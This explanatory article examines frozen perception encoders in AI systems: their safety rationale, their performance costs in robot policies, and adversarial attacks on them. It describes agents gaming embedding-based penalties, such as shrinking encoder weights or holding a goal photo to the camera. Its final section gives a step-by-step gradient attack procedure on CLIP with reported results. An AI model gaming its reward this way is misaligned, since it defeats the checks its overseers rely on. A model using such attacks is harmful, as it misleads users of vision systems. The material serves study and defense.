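# Frozen perception modules as fixed targets for adversarial inputs

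## What a frozen perception module is and who might attack it

A perception module is the part of an AI system that turns raw input, such as a camera image, into a form the rest of the system can use. In most current systems it is a neural network called an encoder, and its output is a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers often freeze the encoder, which means they stop updating its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while they train or run everything else. They usually do this to save computing time. Freezing may also make an agent safer, because if training cannot change its perception, the agent cannot learn to perceive whatever earns the best score. But freezing is also a security risk, because attackers can study the encoder for as long as they like, and an input that fools it will keep working.

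### The encoder and what sits on top of it

A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures. A common way to build one is to join an existing language model to CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to match pictures with their captions. *PA-Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, lists models that pair a CLIP-type encoder with Vicuna, Yi-LLM or DeepSeek-LLM.

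CLIP's image encoder converts each small patch of a photograph into several hundred numbers. A small connecting network, the projection layer, converts those numbers into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer without ever receiving the pixels. If the encoder converts a photograph of a dog into the numbers it would normally output for a cat, the language model will most likely describe a cat, however good it is with language.

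The encoder is a function f with weights θ, and the embedding of an image x is z = f_θ(x). The downstream system, which takes the embedding as input, is a function h with weights φ, and its answer is y = h_φ(z). Ordinary training adjusts both θ and φ to reduce the error in y, while training with a frozen encoder adjusts only φ. Even when the encoder is frozen, anyone who has its weights can calculate how the embedding would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, and most attacks use this calculation.

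The downstream system can be much simpler than a language model. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) examines detectors of AI-generated images that use frozen encoders, including CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. The downstream system can also control a robot. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, passes the robot's camera images through a visual encoder and a language model to an action head, which outputs movements.

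### Frozen for whom

In everyday practice, "frozen" means only that the training run cannot change the encoder's weights. An engineer marks the weights as not trainable and the training program skips them, but the engineer can still replace the encoder later. That is enough for the safety argument, provided the process that scores and updates the agent cannot change the weights.

Under a stricter freeze, the maintainers can't change the weights either. The weights might sit in read-only memory in a device already in the field, or a regulator might have certified one exact version. Attackers care about this second kind of freeze because they benefit when the same weights stay in service longer. An encoder that its makers replaced every month, using data the agent had no influence over, would satisfy the safety argument but give attackers a changing target, which may or may not stop them.

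Agents that can edit their own code raise a harder version of the question. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that, in a program that rewrites its own source, any region holding a safety rule can be overwritten by some viable sequence of self-edits. Adding an evaluator that vetoes bad edits does not help, because the evaluator's code is in the same source and can be overwritten too. An unconditional guarantee therefore needs a guard outside the program, such as a runtime, a piece of hardware or an institution that the program cannot modify. The argument does not estimate how likely such overwriting is. It also does not apply to a vision-language model that only answers questions, since that model does not edit its source. For an agent that can write to its own files, however, a "do not train" flag stored in those files is only a convention, because the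 agent can change it.

### Where the safety idea comes from

In *Not a Stochastic Parrot, but Heterogeneous Rationality*, a position paper that has not been peer reviewed, Lin, Xu and Li (2025) note that an AI receives rules as symbols, such as words, laws or lines of a specification. A symbol has no meaning of its own. Training gives it one, and a system that keeps learning can give it another. For example, the rule "You must not harm humans" can keep the same wording while the system's notion of "harm" or "humans" changes, so that the system complies in form only. They distinguish this from reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in a rule whose meaning has not changed.

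Their remedy is to give AI systems artificial "neural organs" that perceive costs comparable to the internal and external ones that restrain people, such as shame or social penalties. They leave open how symbolic rules could become "neural rules or neural structures" that developers implant in an agent.

Lin, Xu and Li do not go as far as calling for frozen perception modules. Appendix A refers to Appendix O.2 for details, but O.2 discusses how agents communicate, either by exchanging internal vectors directly or through symbols such as words, and does not specify that the implanted structures should be static. The closest passage is a footnote that counts a trained AI that has stopped learning as a static symbolic system, one that creates no new symbols and gives no old symbol a new meaning. A frozen encoder fits that description reasonably well.

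Lin, Xu and Li also concede that a system which does not learn on its own can still break its constraints, since its designers cannot list every situation in advance. In one of their anecdotes, a schoolbook said that a Soviet army dog's body was returned to its "motherland", and a Chinese pupil asked why anyone would send it to China. The word had meant China in every earlier lesson, so the pupil's wrong definition had worked until then. An encoder can hold similar misconceptions, and freezing preserves them. Lin, Xu and Li rely on definitions and thought experiments, so they give a reason to worry about drifting meanings but do not measure how often meanings drift.

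Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more concrete proposal in slides for a physics and AI colloquium (LeCun, 2022). He splits an agent's cost module in two. The intrinsic cost, which he labels "immutable", is hard-wired. The trainable cost, or critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the module's output as a single number for the agent's "discomfort". The intrinsic cost would register things such as damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints, and the agent plans its actions to keep that cost low over the long run. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes on the design, the perception module influences the critic, and changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

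LeCun hard-wires the cost, which is a separate module from perception, but his design also gives a reason to freeze perception. On his slides, the intrinsic cost is a function of s, the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world, and that estimate depends on perception. Suppose the cost is high for every embedding in the region where the encoder places pictures of a broken robot arm. If later training moves those pictures to another region, the cost drops even though the arm is still broken and the cost function is unchanged. So anyone who wants a hard-wired cost to keep its meaning has a reason to freeze the encoder too, or at least to exclude it from any training that rewards low cost. LeCun does not draw that conclusion in the slides.

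Some people favor separate perception modules for other reasons. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) proposes a specialist pretrained encoder for each sense, modeled on the brain's cortex, so that developers could train, inspect and debug each one independently. The encoders in such a design are obvious parts to freeze, whether or not its developers have safety in mind.

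### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. The attacker starts from an ordinary image x and looks for a change δ such that

h(f(x + δ)) ≠ h(f(x)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most four steps, which people rarely notice. Budgets differ between papers and even within one. *PA-Attack* compares most methods at 2/255 but tests one rival, which works without the target's weights, at 16/255. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its budget. Some attackers drop the limit on strength and confine the change to one area, as with a printed sticker in the scene. This is called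 an adversarial patch.

An attacker can leave h out of the formula and work on the embedding alone. In an untargeted attack, the attacker moves f(x + δ) as far as possible from f(x), hoping to cause some error downstream. In a targeted attack, the attacker moves the embedding towards a chosen embedding, so that the system describes a particular thing that is not there.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has all the target's weights, including those of the encoder and the downstream system. A black-box attacker has none of them and must either query the target or prepare the attack on a surrogate, a different model they do have, and hope that it transfers. A grey-box attacker has part of the system. For example, *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) studies an attacker who can read OpenVLA's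 visual encoder and projection layer, including their gradients, but cannot access the internals of the language model or the action head, or touch the robot's surroundings. Papers use these labels differently. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) calls its setting white-box because the attacker has full access to the vision encoder, but that attacker is grey-box with respect to the whole vision-language model.

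The grey-box case is the natural one for a public, frozen encoder with a private system on top. *Backbone is All You Need* gives a partial picture of what an attacker can do with only the encoder's weights, based on fake-image detectors. The detectors held up well against an attack on the encoder's raw output features. They did much worse when the perturbation targeted the linear layer that follows the encoder, and worse still against SIAA, the paper's own grey-box method, whose success rates were comparable to those of a standard white-box attack. *PA-Attack* likewise finds that earlier grey-box methods struggled to fool vision-language models across different tasks when they had small budgets and few steps. Both papers promote new attacks, which creates some incentive to find the old ones weak. Still, the pattern is plausible, because changing an embedding is easier than changing it in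 a way that affects the downstream system.

### Two ways to move an embedding

The embedding f_θ(x) depends on the input x and the weights θ, and a different adversary can change each. An outsider can change x by editing an image file or sticking a pattern on a wall. The agent's own training can change θ, and it tends to produce any change that raises the score, including a distortion of perception, even if no one intends it.

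Freezing removes the second route but not the first. An agent that acts in the world also has some control over where its camera points, so training could still shape φ so that the agent seeks out scenes the frozen encoder happens to misread in the agent's favour.

### Fixed, known and shared

A perception module's weights can be fixed, known to the attacker, or shared by many systems. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, but people who object to frozen encoders often conflate them. If the weights are fixed, the attacker has more time, because an attack that works once keeps working. If they are known, the attacker can calculate an attack instead of guessing. If they are shared, one attack reaches every system that uses them. The first three cases below are invented but ordinary, and each has only one of these properties.

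| Encoder | Fixed | Known to the attacker | Shared by many systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory trains its own inspection encoder once and keeps it on its own servers | yes | no | no |
| A laboratory retrains the encoder in its one robot every week and publishes each version | no | yes | no |
| A company rents out a secret encoder over the internet and updates it without notice | no | no | yes |
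| Unmodified CLIP inside many vision-language models | yes | yes | yes |

Some cases fall in between. If a team downloads a public encoder and fine-tunes it privately, nobody else has the resulting weights, but an attacker knows the original ones.

Published attacks concentrate on the case in the last row. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* points out that an attacker can prepare images on an open-source model and use them against any system with the same vision encoder. That depends on the weights being public and on other systems using them. Freezing the encoder matters only because it gives the attacker more time; the attack would work just as well today on a copy of CLIP that its owners planned to retrain tomorrow. By contrast, an attacker has years to work on the encoder of the factory in the first row, but without the weights, or a similar model to practise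 on, can do little except send in images and observe the results.

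## What freezing keeps out of reach of the agent's training

Freezing a perception module gives attackers more time, but it also keeps the agent's own training from distorting perception. The benefit depends on how often training would otherwise cause such distortion. Research on systems that combine neural networks with written rules has documented this distortion in detail. There is less evidence of it in agents that act in the world, and freezing often makes those agents worse at their tasks.

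### How a score reaches the encoder's weights

During training, a program scores the system's answer y with a loss L, a number that is high when the answer is bad. To work out how to change the encoder's weights θ, the program uses the chain rule:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

The first factor is how much the loss changes with the answer, the middle factor is how much the answer changes with the embedding z, and the last is how much z changes when a weight changes slightly. The program multiplies them and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η·∂L/∂θ, where the learning rate η sets the step size.

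In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and then gets a score. The training program usually can't differentiate through the physical world, so it makes the actions that preceded a high score more likely. The probabilities of those actions depend on z, so the score still affects θ.

Freezing removes the update to θ. This matters because the formula doesn't measure whether the embedding is accurate. An accurate embedding usually lowers the loss, which is why training works, but if an inaccurate one lowers it further, training that updates θ will tend towards the inaccurate one.

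Developers can also undo a freeze by accident. They often fine-tune large models with adapters, which are small trainable additions to existing layers. If they attach adapters to the encoder, its original weights stay the same but its embeddings change. The safety argument requires the whole function from image to embedding to stay fixed.

### An agent that shrinks the distance to its goal

Suppose an agent stands at position s = 2 on a line and its goal is at g = 5. Its encoder has a single weight, a, and turns a position into an embedding by multiplying it by a. The agent's penalty is the squared distance between the embedding of where it is and the embedding of where it should be:

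L = (a·s − a·g)² = a²(s − g)² = 9a²

At a = 1 the penalty is 9. The agent can lower it by walking towards 5, but a smaller a also lowers it. The derivative is ∂L/∂a = 2a(s − g)² = 18a, so at a learning rate of 0.01 each training step replaces a with a − 0.18a = 0.82a. After ten steps a is about 0.14 and the penalty is about 0.17, but the agent is still at 2 and the encoder outputs nearly the same number for every position.

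Real training could change both the encoder and where the agent goes. To imitate that, let the program adjust the position s directly, at the same learning rate. After ten steps:

| What training can change | a | Distance to the goal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the encoder | 0.14 | 3.00 | 0.17 |
| The encoder and the position | 0.16 | 2.82 | 0.22 |
| Only the position (encoder frozen) | 1.00 | 2.45 | 6.01 |

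An engineer who looked only at the penalty would rank the frozen agent worst of the three, though it has moved furthest. More training does not bring the agent in the middle row to its goal. When the steps are very small, the squared distance minus a² stays at its starting value of 8, so a shrinks to zero while the agent is still about 2.8 from its goal. The frozen agent eventually reaches its goal because it can lower its penalty only by moving.

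The example depends on the agent computing its penalty from its own embeddings. If the penalty came from an external measurement of (s − g)², shrinking a would not reduce it. LeCun's proposed agent is vulnerable to this problem because its hard-wired cost is a function of its internal estimate of the world. Any robot that judges its progress by comparing the embedding of its camera image with the embedding of a goal image is also vulnerable.

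Freezing a is also not enough if another trainable number comes after it. With a penalty of (b·a·s − b·a·g)², training can lower the penalty by shrinking b instead. Training must therefore be unable to change anything between the camera and the score.

Engineers already meet this collapse when they train encoders. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's video encoder of the same name by hiding parts of a video and predicting their embeddings from the visible parts. An encoder that gave every video the same embedding would make the predictions perfect but would be useless. To prevent that, they stopped gradients from flowing through the target embeddings, so that training could not lower the loss by adjusting them. The targets come from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's.

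*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer match to the shrinking b. Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, the robot policy introduced earlier, on demonstrations of a robot arm at work, and added a second loss that kept its internal image features close to those of a separate, frozen encoder. The two kinds of features have different lengths, 4,096 numbers and 768, so a small network called a projector converted one into the other. In tests with changes such as unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions, the robot succeeded 54% of the time with a trainable projector and 61% with a frozen one. When textures or backgrounds changed, the two versions did about equally well. Kachaev and colleagues suspect that the trainable projector learned to satisfy the second loss on its own, leaving the policy's features uncorrected, but they did not test that explanation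 directly.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Scoring the agent from outside prevents the collapse in the example, but perception can still go wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) surveys failures called reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gives correct answers that obey its rules even though its perception gets the concepts wrong.

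In the systems they study, a neural network called the concept extractor turns an image into named concepts such as "pedestrian" or "red light". A fixed layer of logic then applies written rules to those concepts and outputs a decision. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers usually label only the correct decision. As a result, "pedestrian" in a rule means whatever the network learned to output under that name. This is a concrete case of the worry Lin, Xu and Li raised about symbols.

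The main example is a simplified driving task, based on a set of dashcam images called BDD-OIA. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go. A network that swaps the two concepts makes no mistakes on this task. Now suppose that someone installs the same network in an ambulance, whose rules allow it to pass red lights in an emergency:

| In front of the vehicle | Output of the swapped network | Ordinary rule, correct or swapped | Emergency rule, correct | Emergency rule, swapped |
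|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light only | pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

More data of the same kind would not reveal the swap. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) pointed out that such a model can classify even an exhaustive training set perfectly. Checks that rely on the concepts fail too. An engineer might prove that the vehicle always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active, but since that concept actually detects red lights, the proof would show only that the vehicle stops when it detects a red light.

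Two conditions make shortcuts possible. The rules must allow more than one combination of concepts to produce the same decision, and the network must be flexible enough to learn a wrong combination. Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a decision. Then count every map α for which

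β(α(g)) = β(g) for all g in the training data,

and subtract one for the correct map. In the table, one combination of concepts leads to "go" and three lead to "stop". The network can report any of the three "stop" combinations for each of the three, so 3³ = 27 maps fit the data, and 26 of them are wrong.

Restricting the network greatly reduces the number of shortcuts. If the rule is that two binary digits must differ, an unrestricted network has 15 shortcuts. A network that reads each digit separately, using the same weights for both, has only one: reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. If the rule specifies the sum of the digits instead, the restricted network has no shortcuts.

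A set of rules can prevent any two concepts from trading places and still allow a longer cycle, in which one concept takes the place of a second, the second of a third, and so on. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) constructs such a case, so checking only pairs of concepts is not enough.

Marconato and colleagues cite many papers in which ordinary training produced shortcuts on benchmarks, but they concede that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. They also say that shortcuts are harmless if the system only has to make accurate decisions on the original task. Shortcuts cause harm when someone reuses the concepts or relies on them to explain or verify what the system does.

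The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the decisions. This takes a lot of labeling, and in the worst case every possible combination of concepts needs labels. Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks at once. For example, a network can misread two handwritten digits and still get their sum right, but requiring the correct product as well can leave only the correct reading of each digit. Developers can also add a rule, such as that a light can't be red and green at the same time. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights would then break the rule when it sees a pedestrian in front of a green light.

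In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use a handful of labelled examples per concept and have the network classify new images by their similarity to them. They report large improvements in the learned concepts, including on BDD-OIA. In Marconato and colleagues' survey, however, none of the four strategies with a BDD-OIA result, including this one, removed every shortcut on that dataset. If shortcuts remain, developers can train several networks that solve the task with different concepts and average their outputs, so that the system is uncertain about the concepts on which the networks disagree.

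Freezing is not among the ten strategies in the survey's comparison, but its effect follows from the formula. A frozen extractor can implement only the map it already has, so training on the rule's output cannot make it learn a shortcut. The concepts stay correct if developers taught them properly beforehand, but if the extractor already swaps pedestrians and red lights, freezing makes the swap permanent. People usually intend to reuse a frozen encoder, and *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that the error surfaces only later, in tasks that reuse the concepts.

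### Agents that learn on top of a frozen encoder

Early evidence from agents comes from work on curiosity. A curious agent predicts what it will observe next and gets a reward when the prediction is wrong, which pushes it towards unfamiliar places. It usually predicts embeddings, so the encoder affects the reward. If training the encoder makes every embedding the same, every prediction is right and the reward disappears. Even when the encoder is learning well, its embeddings keep changing, so a familiar room can become hard to predict again. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021) accordingly lists stability over time among the properties of good features.

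In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues tested several encoders with agents whose only reward was curiosity, across 54 environments that included Atari games and Super Mario Bros. One encoder was a network with random weights that were never trained. The others used raw pixels, features learned by compressing and reconstructing images, and features learned by inferring which action led from one image to the next.

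According to *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, the random encoder performed well during training, but learned features generalised better when the environment changed. The random encoder's stability is a plausible reason it did so well despite having no knowledge of the world. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding* tried to combine that stability with better generalisation by training an encoder first and then freezing it. These results are old and mostly come from games, so they are weak evidence of how a modern robot would perform.

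V-JEPA 2 is a much larger test of the same recipe. Assran and colleagues trained the encoder, which has up to a billion weights, on more than a million hours of video. They then froze it and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the next embedding from the current one and a proposed movement. To act, the robot gets a photograph of the goal. A planning program samples possible movements, predicts the embedding each would lead to, and looks for the movement that minimises

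‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here P is the prediction network, a is now the proposed movement, s is the state of the arm, z is the current embedding, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The formula is the toy agent's penalty with about 360,000 numbers per embedding instead of one. If training could have changed the encoder at this stage, it could have made every prediction correct by making all embeddings equal, and every movement would have looked equally good.

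Assran and colleagues ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arm always reached its target position. It picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an existing robot policy they fine-tuned for comparison, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each figure averages ten trials in each laboratory. The results show that a robot can do useful work with a frozen encoder, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the better performance to freezing.

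A more recent paper, *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026), describes a plan to improve a robot policy by reinforcement learning with a world model, a network that predicts future embeddings. The developers freeze the policy's encoder during fine-tuning because, if it changed, its embeddings would no longer match the ones the world model predicts. But they first chose a policy whose earlier training had updated the encoder, because they doubted that an encoder trained only on questions about pictures would record everything a robot needs, such as each object's exact location.

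### What freezing costs in performance

*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced the policy of that name, supports that doubt. It compared frozen and trainable vision encoders in two policies built from different pretrained models. In both, training the encoder led to significantly higher success rates, and the robots with frozen encoders sometimes moved unstably. Earlier work on vision-language models had instead found that freezing the encoder gave better results. Those models only had to describe pictures or answer questions about them, which is close to what their encoders had already learned to do.

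In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned several vision-language models into robot policies. Freezing the vision encoder lowered the success rate by 21 to 42 percentage points on SimplerEnv, a simulator with four tabletop tasks. Freezing the language part mattered less. They did not test physical robots.

The worst result for freezing is in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, where Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA with and without a frozen encoder. When the robot had to pick up an unfamiliar object, the ordinary version succeeded in 49% of trials and the frozen version in 3%. Across all 13 kinds of test, the frozen version never did better than 5%. They say the frozen features no longer matched the changing action components.

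That explanation doesn't seem sufficient, since the downstream part could have adapted to fixed features, as it did with V-JEPA 2. There may have been a fault in the set-up, like the one *VLA-Adapter* (2025) describes in a related system, OpenVLA-OFT, which stopped working when its entire vision-language backbone was frozen. The paper traces that failure to the code, which relied on extra inputs that started at zero and that the freeze kept from being trained. Nobody has shown that the same thing happened to Kachaev and colleagues, but a near-zero score is weak evidence about freezing in general.

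The same paper documents what training does to perception when the encoder is not frozen. OpenVLA started out as Prismatic, a vision-language model, before its developers trained it on robot movements. Kachaev and colleagues showed both models scenes containing boards with various symbols and asked whether a given symbol was there and where. OpenVLA did much worse on most kinds:

| Kind of symbol | Prismatic, before action training | OpenVLA, after action training |
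|---|---|---|
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Colours | 69% | 69% |

Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survived because it helps a robot find the right object, whereas their robot data contained little that required reading a traffic sign. Training did not penalise the loss of a distinction that did not affect the score, which is a concern for anyone who wants a robot to obey a warning sign it rarely encounters in training.

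Freezing the encoder would probably have prevented only part of the damage. Kachaev and colleagues found that their second loss worked better on the middle layers of the language model than on the encoder, and they conclude that most of the deterioration happens in those later layers. A frozen encoder can still distinguish traffic signs while the layers after it stop using the distinction, as happens when b shrinks.

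Two approaches get some of both benefits. Kachaev and colleagues let the policy's encoder train while a second loss aligns its features with those of a frozen encoder. Success with unfamiliar objects rose from 49% to 61%, but most of the lost knowledge of symbols did not come back. Zhang and colleagues gave an encoder training relevant to robot control and then froze it, which also improved performance. The second approach supports the safety argument better, provided the first stage teaches the encoder to predict recorded actions and does not reward it for the agent's own score. Freezing also protects the encoder from later poisoning, in which an outsider plants bad training data.

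### What the agent can still do

A frozen encoder still responds to whatever is in front of the camera, and the agent has some control over that. Suppose a robot's penalty is the distance between the embedding of its camera image and the embedding of a goal photograph. The robot could lower the penalty by tidying the table to match the photograph or by holding the photograph up to the camera, which may be quicker. Similarly, a curious agent could keep watching a screen of random static, which is never predictable and so keeps producing reward. Neither behaviour changes the encoder's weights. The agent doesn't need to intend a deception, because training or planning will favour whichever behaviour scores best.

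Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on a task in which the correct movement was 10 centimetres along one axis, and calculated the penalty for many possible movements. The lowest penalty was at about 5 centimetres. This did little harm because the robot looked and planned again after each movement, and in the reaching tests it ended up within 4 centimetres of its goal. The error belongs to the whole system, including the network that predicts embeddings, and isn't a case of an agent exploiting its encoder. But it shows that a planner minimising distance in a frozen embedding space can choose a movement that is wrong in physical space.

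The more possibilities a planner searches, the more likely it is to find one where the gap is large. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unlike anything in the training data, and this limit also keeps the search where the predictions are fairly reliable. An agent that learns over months in an open environment searches much more widely. Mathematically, it is solving a version of the attacker's problem, which is to find an input x that moves the encoder's output f(x) to a favourable place. The agent can change x only by moving itself and the objects around it, whereas an attacker with the encoder's weights can calculate which pixels to change.

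## How an attack on a fixed encoder is computed

Training uses the chain rule to adjust an encoder's weights, and the same rule gives the effect of each pixel on the embedding. An attacker who has the weights can use these effects to choose how to change the pixels, which takes a few seconds per image on a single graphics card.

### Why small changes add up

The simplest possible encoder outputs one number, a weighted sum of its inputs:

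z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker may change each value by up to 4/255, or about 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1. To raise z as far as possible, the attacker adds 0.0157 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes z the same way, and z rises by

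150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

If the attacker instead chose the sign of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, which here is 388, so z would shift by only about 388 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006. Both altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the first moves the output 388 times as far.

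A shift of 2.36 is also large compared with ordinary outputs. If the weights have random signs and the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the magnitude of z for an unaltered image is typically about 0.22. The attacker's advantage over chance grows with the number of inputs, and is a factor of 55 for a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels.

Real encoders also tolerate accidental damage much better than deliberate changes. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on top of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. It correctly classified 96.3% of clean images, 95.8% of heavily compressed ones and 94.5% of blurred ones. An attack on the classifier that changed pixel values by about 1% of their range reduced its accuracy to zero.

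### Following the gradient

In a real encoder, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so no fixed list of signs works for every image. But for any particular image, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which lists how much an objective would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The gradient is accurate only close to that image, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and steps again. This method is called projected gradient descent.

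To push an embedding away from its origin, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(x)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f is the encoder, x the original image and ε the perturbation budget. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the original image through the encoder and store its embedding.
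2. Make a copy of the image and add a little random noise.
3. Run the copy through the encoder and calculate the cosine between its embedding and the stored one.
4. Calculate the gradient of that cosine with respect to every pixel value.
5. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the cosine.
6. Clip the result, which means pulling back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid colour range.
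7. Repeat steps 3 to 6.

Step 2 adds noise because the cosine is exactly 1 for an unaltered copy. That is its maximum, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure for 100 steps, with a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 2/255 or 4/255. Even with the larger budget, a pixel value can reach its limit in four steps, so most of the 100 steps only revise which way each value should move. This may be why the attack still reduced performance by 84.4% with only ten steps.

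Pulfer and colleagues subtract the average embedding to correct for encoders whose embeddings all share a large common part. For instance, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 even though they differ in the only number that varies. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The researchers run the attack for 50 steps with a limit of 8/255, then round the result to whole colour levels, save it as an image file and reload it before testing. Otherwise, the attack might depend on fractions of a colour level that an ordinary image file can't store.

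To pull the embedding towards a chosen target instead, the attacker picks a second image, x_t, and solves

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_t)‖, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The bars mean the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. The procedure is the same, except that the attacker stores the embedding of x_t in step 1 and reduces the distance to it in step 5.

### Why the attacker needs no labels

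An attack on a complete classifier usually tries to increase its error, so the attacker needs the correct answer for each image and a way to calculate gradients through the downstream system. An attack on the encoder instead uses an embedding as its reference, which the attacker can get by running the encoder on any image. The computation is the same whether the victim's system writes captions, answers questions or searches a photo library. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes attackers of this kind, who buy or download an encoder and know little about the tasks it is used for.

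In a targeted attack, an exact match between the embeddings of the perturbed input and the target would guarantee success downstream. If f(x + δ) = f(x_t), then h(f(x + δ)) = h(f(x_t)) for every downstream system h, because h receives only the embedding. In practice the two embeddings only come close, and h could still produce different outputs for them.

Pushing an embedding away offers no such guarantee, since h may ignore whatever part of it changed. Mei and colleagues prove a partial one for vision-language models with a linear projection layer, W. If the encoder's output changes by Δz, the language model's input changes by at least

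σ_min(W) · ‖Δz‖

where σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, is the least factor by which W scales any change. They measured it at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that combines CLIP with a language model. By that measure, at least about 60% of any change gets through.

This works because the projection layer turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so it doesn't have to discard anything. If a linear layer reduced 1,024 numbers to a single score, its output would be unaffected by changes in 1,023 of the 1,024 independent directions. That may explain why the fake-image detectors in *Backbone is All You Need* withstood an attack on the encoder's raw features. The bound doesn't guarantee that the language model's answer changes, and only experiments can establish whether it does.

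### What attacks on the encoder alone achieve

In *VEAttack* (ICLR 2026), Mei and colleagues attacked CLIP inside three vision-language models: OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. CLIP outputs one embedding for the whole image, called the class token, and one for each of 256 patches. Earlier attacks changed the class token, but these language models take the patch embeddings as input. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that attacking the class token moves the patch embeddings at most about 3/√256, or 0.19, times as far as attacking them directly.

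Their tests support attacking the patches. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 115.5 to 43.6 when they attacked the class token and to 10.8 when they attacked the patches. Attacking both at once was less effective than attacking the patches alone.

Averaged over the three models, the patch attack had these effects:

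| Test | Unaltered images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Naming objects that are not there (POPE) | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 |

Higher scores are better in every row. Captioning scores fall the most. Mei and colleagues found that the language model attends more to the image when it writes a caption and more to the wording when it answers a question. Guessing probably also raises the question-answering scores. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder of PaliGemma, another vision-language model, without using its language model. PaliGemma's caption score fell from 131.4 to 16.4. It still answered 76% of yes-or-no questions correctly, down from 96%, but guessing would get about half right. On questions that were neither yes-or-no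 nor about numbers, its accuracy fell from 77% to 42%. The question scores therefore probably understate how much visual information the attack destroys.

A single altered image works on every task, which is the main advantage of attacking the encoder. Mei and colleagues compared their attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with APGD, a white-box attack that computes a separate image for each task:

| Attack | Captions (COCO) | General questions (VQAv2) | Knowledge questions (OK-VQA) |
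|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD, computed for captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD, computed for general questions | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD, computed for knowledge questions | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
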